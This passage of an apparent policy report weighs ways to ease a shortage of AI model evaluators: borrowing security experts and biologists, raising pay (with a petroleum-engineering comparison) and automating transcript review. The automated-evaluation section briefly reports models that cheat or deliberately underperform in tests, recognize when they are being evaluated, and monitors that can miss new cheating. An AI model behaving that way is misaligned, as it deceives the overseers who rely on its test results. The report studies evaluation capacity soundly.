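These percentages are invented, since no trial has tested such a course. The closest evidence is that people with relevant skills can contribute without changing careers. AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Borrowing experts this way is quicker than retraining them. But AISI's staff had to supply the knowledge of AI models, and one successful project doesn't show how many firms could do the same work.

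Other employers also want the security experts who could evaluate models. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses, which requires the same experts. Biologists may be easier to find. According to the National Academies, more than 80 percent of new PhDs in the biological sciences went on to temporary research posts, which made them a ready supply of trained people until that supply ran out. That figure is more than 20 years old, and only some of these biologists would know enough about dangerous pathogens to judge a model's answers.

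The National Academies warn that employers who can't find qualified people quickly may hire less qualified ones, who may make more errors and need more supervision. The White House accord does not rule out such hires.

### Higher pay

Petroleum engineering shows that higher pay can draw many more students into a small technical field. In the early 2000s, many American petroleum engineers were close to retirement and few students were training to replace them. Oil companies then explored more as prices rose. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018), in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, report that average starting pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $73,711 in 2008 to $99,111 in 2013. Universities awarded 252 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2003 and 1,383 in 2015.

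The workforce grew from around 20,000 in 2003 to around 35,000 in 2013. That is less than 6 percent a year, and at that rate a field takes about 12 years to double. Evaluator training is much shorter than an engineering degree, so higher pay could increase the number of evaluators faster, provided there are enough teachers.

The boom ended when oil prices fell sharply in 2014 and early 2015. Only two-thirds of the 2015 graduates found jobs in the industry, compared with 95 percent a year earlier. Some universities expanded as the job market was getting worse. Mississippi State, which reopened its program in 2014 after a gap of almost 20 years, expected 25 students in the fall of 2015 and got 67. Demand for AI evaluators could also drop, for example if proposed audit laws fail. If it did, experienced security engineers who had become evaluators could return to their old work more easily than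 people who had trained only as evaluators.

In the short run, higher pay mostly moves existing evaluators between employers. METR hasn't filled its posts at the salaries it offers, so raising them again might only draw people from AISI or other evaluation groups. But higher pay could also help independent organizations keep staff who would otherwise join AI companies, and departures affect the five-year calculation more than any other factor. The companies could respond by raising their own offers, and they have far more money than a nonprofit.

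### Automated evaluation

Software can increase the amount of evaluation without adding people. METR (2026) reports that it has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch models that cheat or deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI used automated attackers to test GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, and its alignment tests included a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, too many for people to read through in the weeks before a release.

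Suppose that evaluators spend 60 percent of their time reading transcripts and that software takes over three-quarters of the reading. An evaluation that used to take 100 hours then takes 55:

40 + (60 × ¼) = 55 hours

Each evaluator can now do about 1.8 times as much. In a field of 1,000, that is equivalent to adding 800 people, far more than any of the courses in the table would add in five years. But even if software did all of the reading, each evaluation would still take 40 hours of human work, so output could rise at most 2.5-fold.

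The example assumes that the software reads transcripts as well as people do. Lawrence Chan told Axios that models are cheating more in tests and learning to recognize when someone is evaluating them. If a monitor misses a new form of cheating, it will miss it in every evaluation that uses that monitor, whereas human readers tend to make different mistakes from one another. Some evaluators would have to spend the time they saved checking the monitors. OpenAI's figures come from tests of its own model, and outside auditors would need deep access to run anything comparable.

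Automation would probably relieve the shortage of junior evaluators first, since it can do much of the routine reading. Senior evaluators would still have to decide what to test and whether a surprising result is real, and they would also have to teach.
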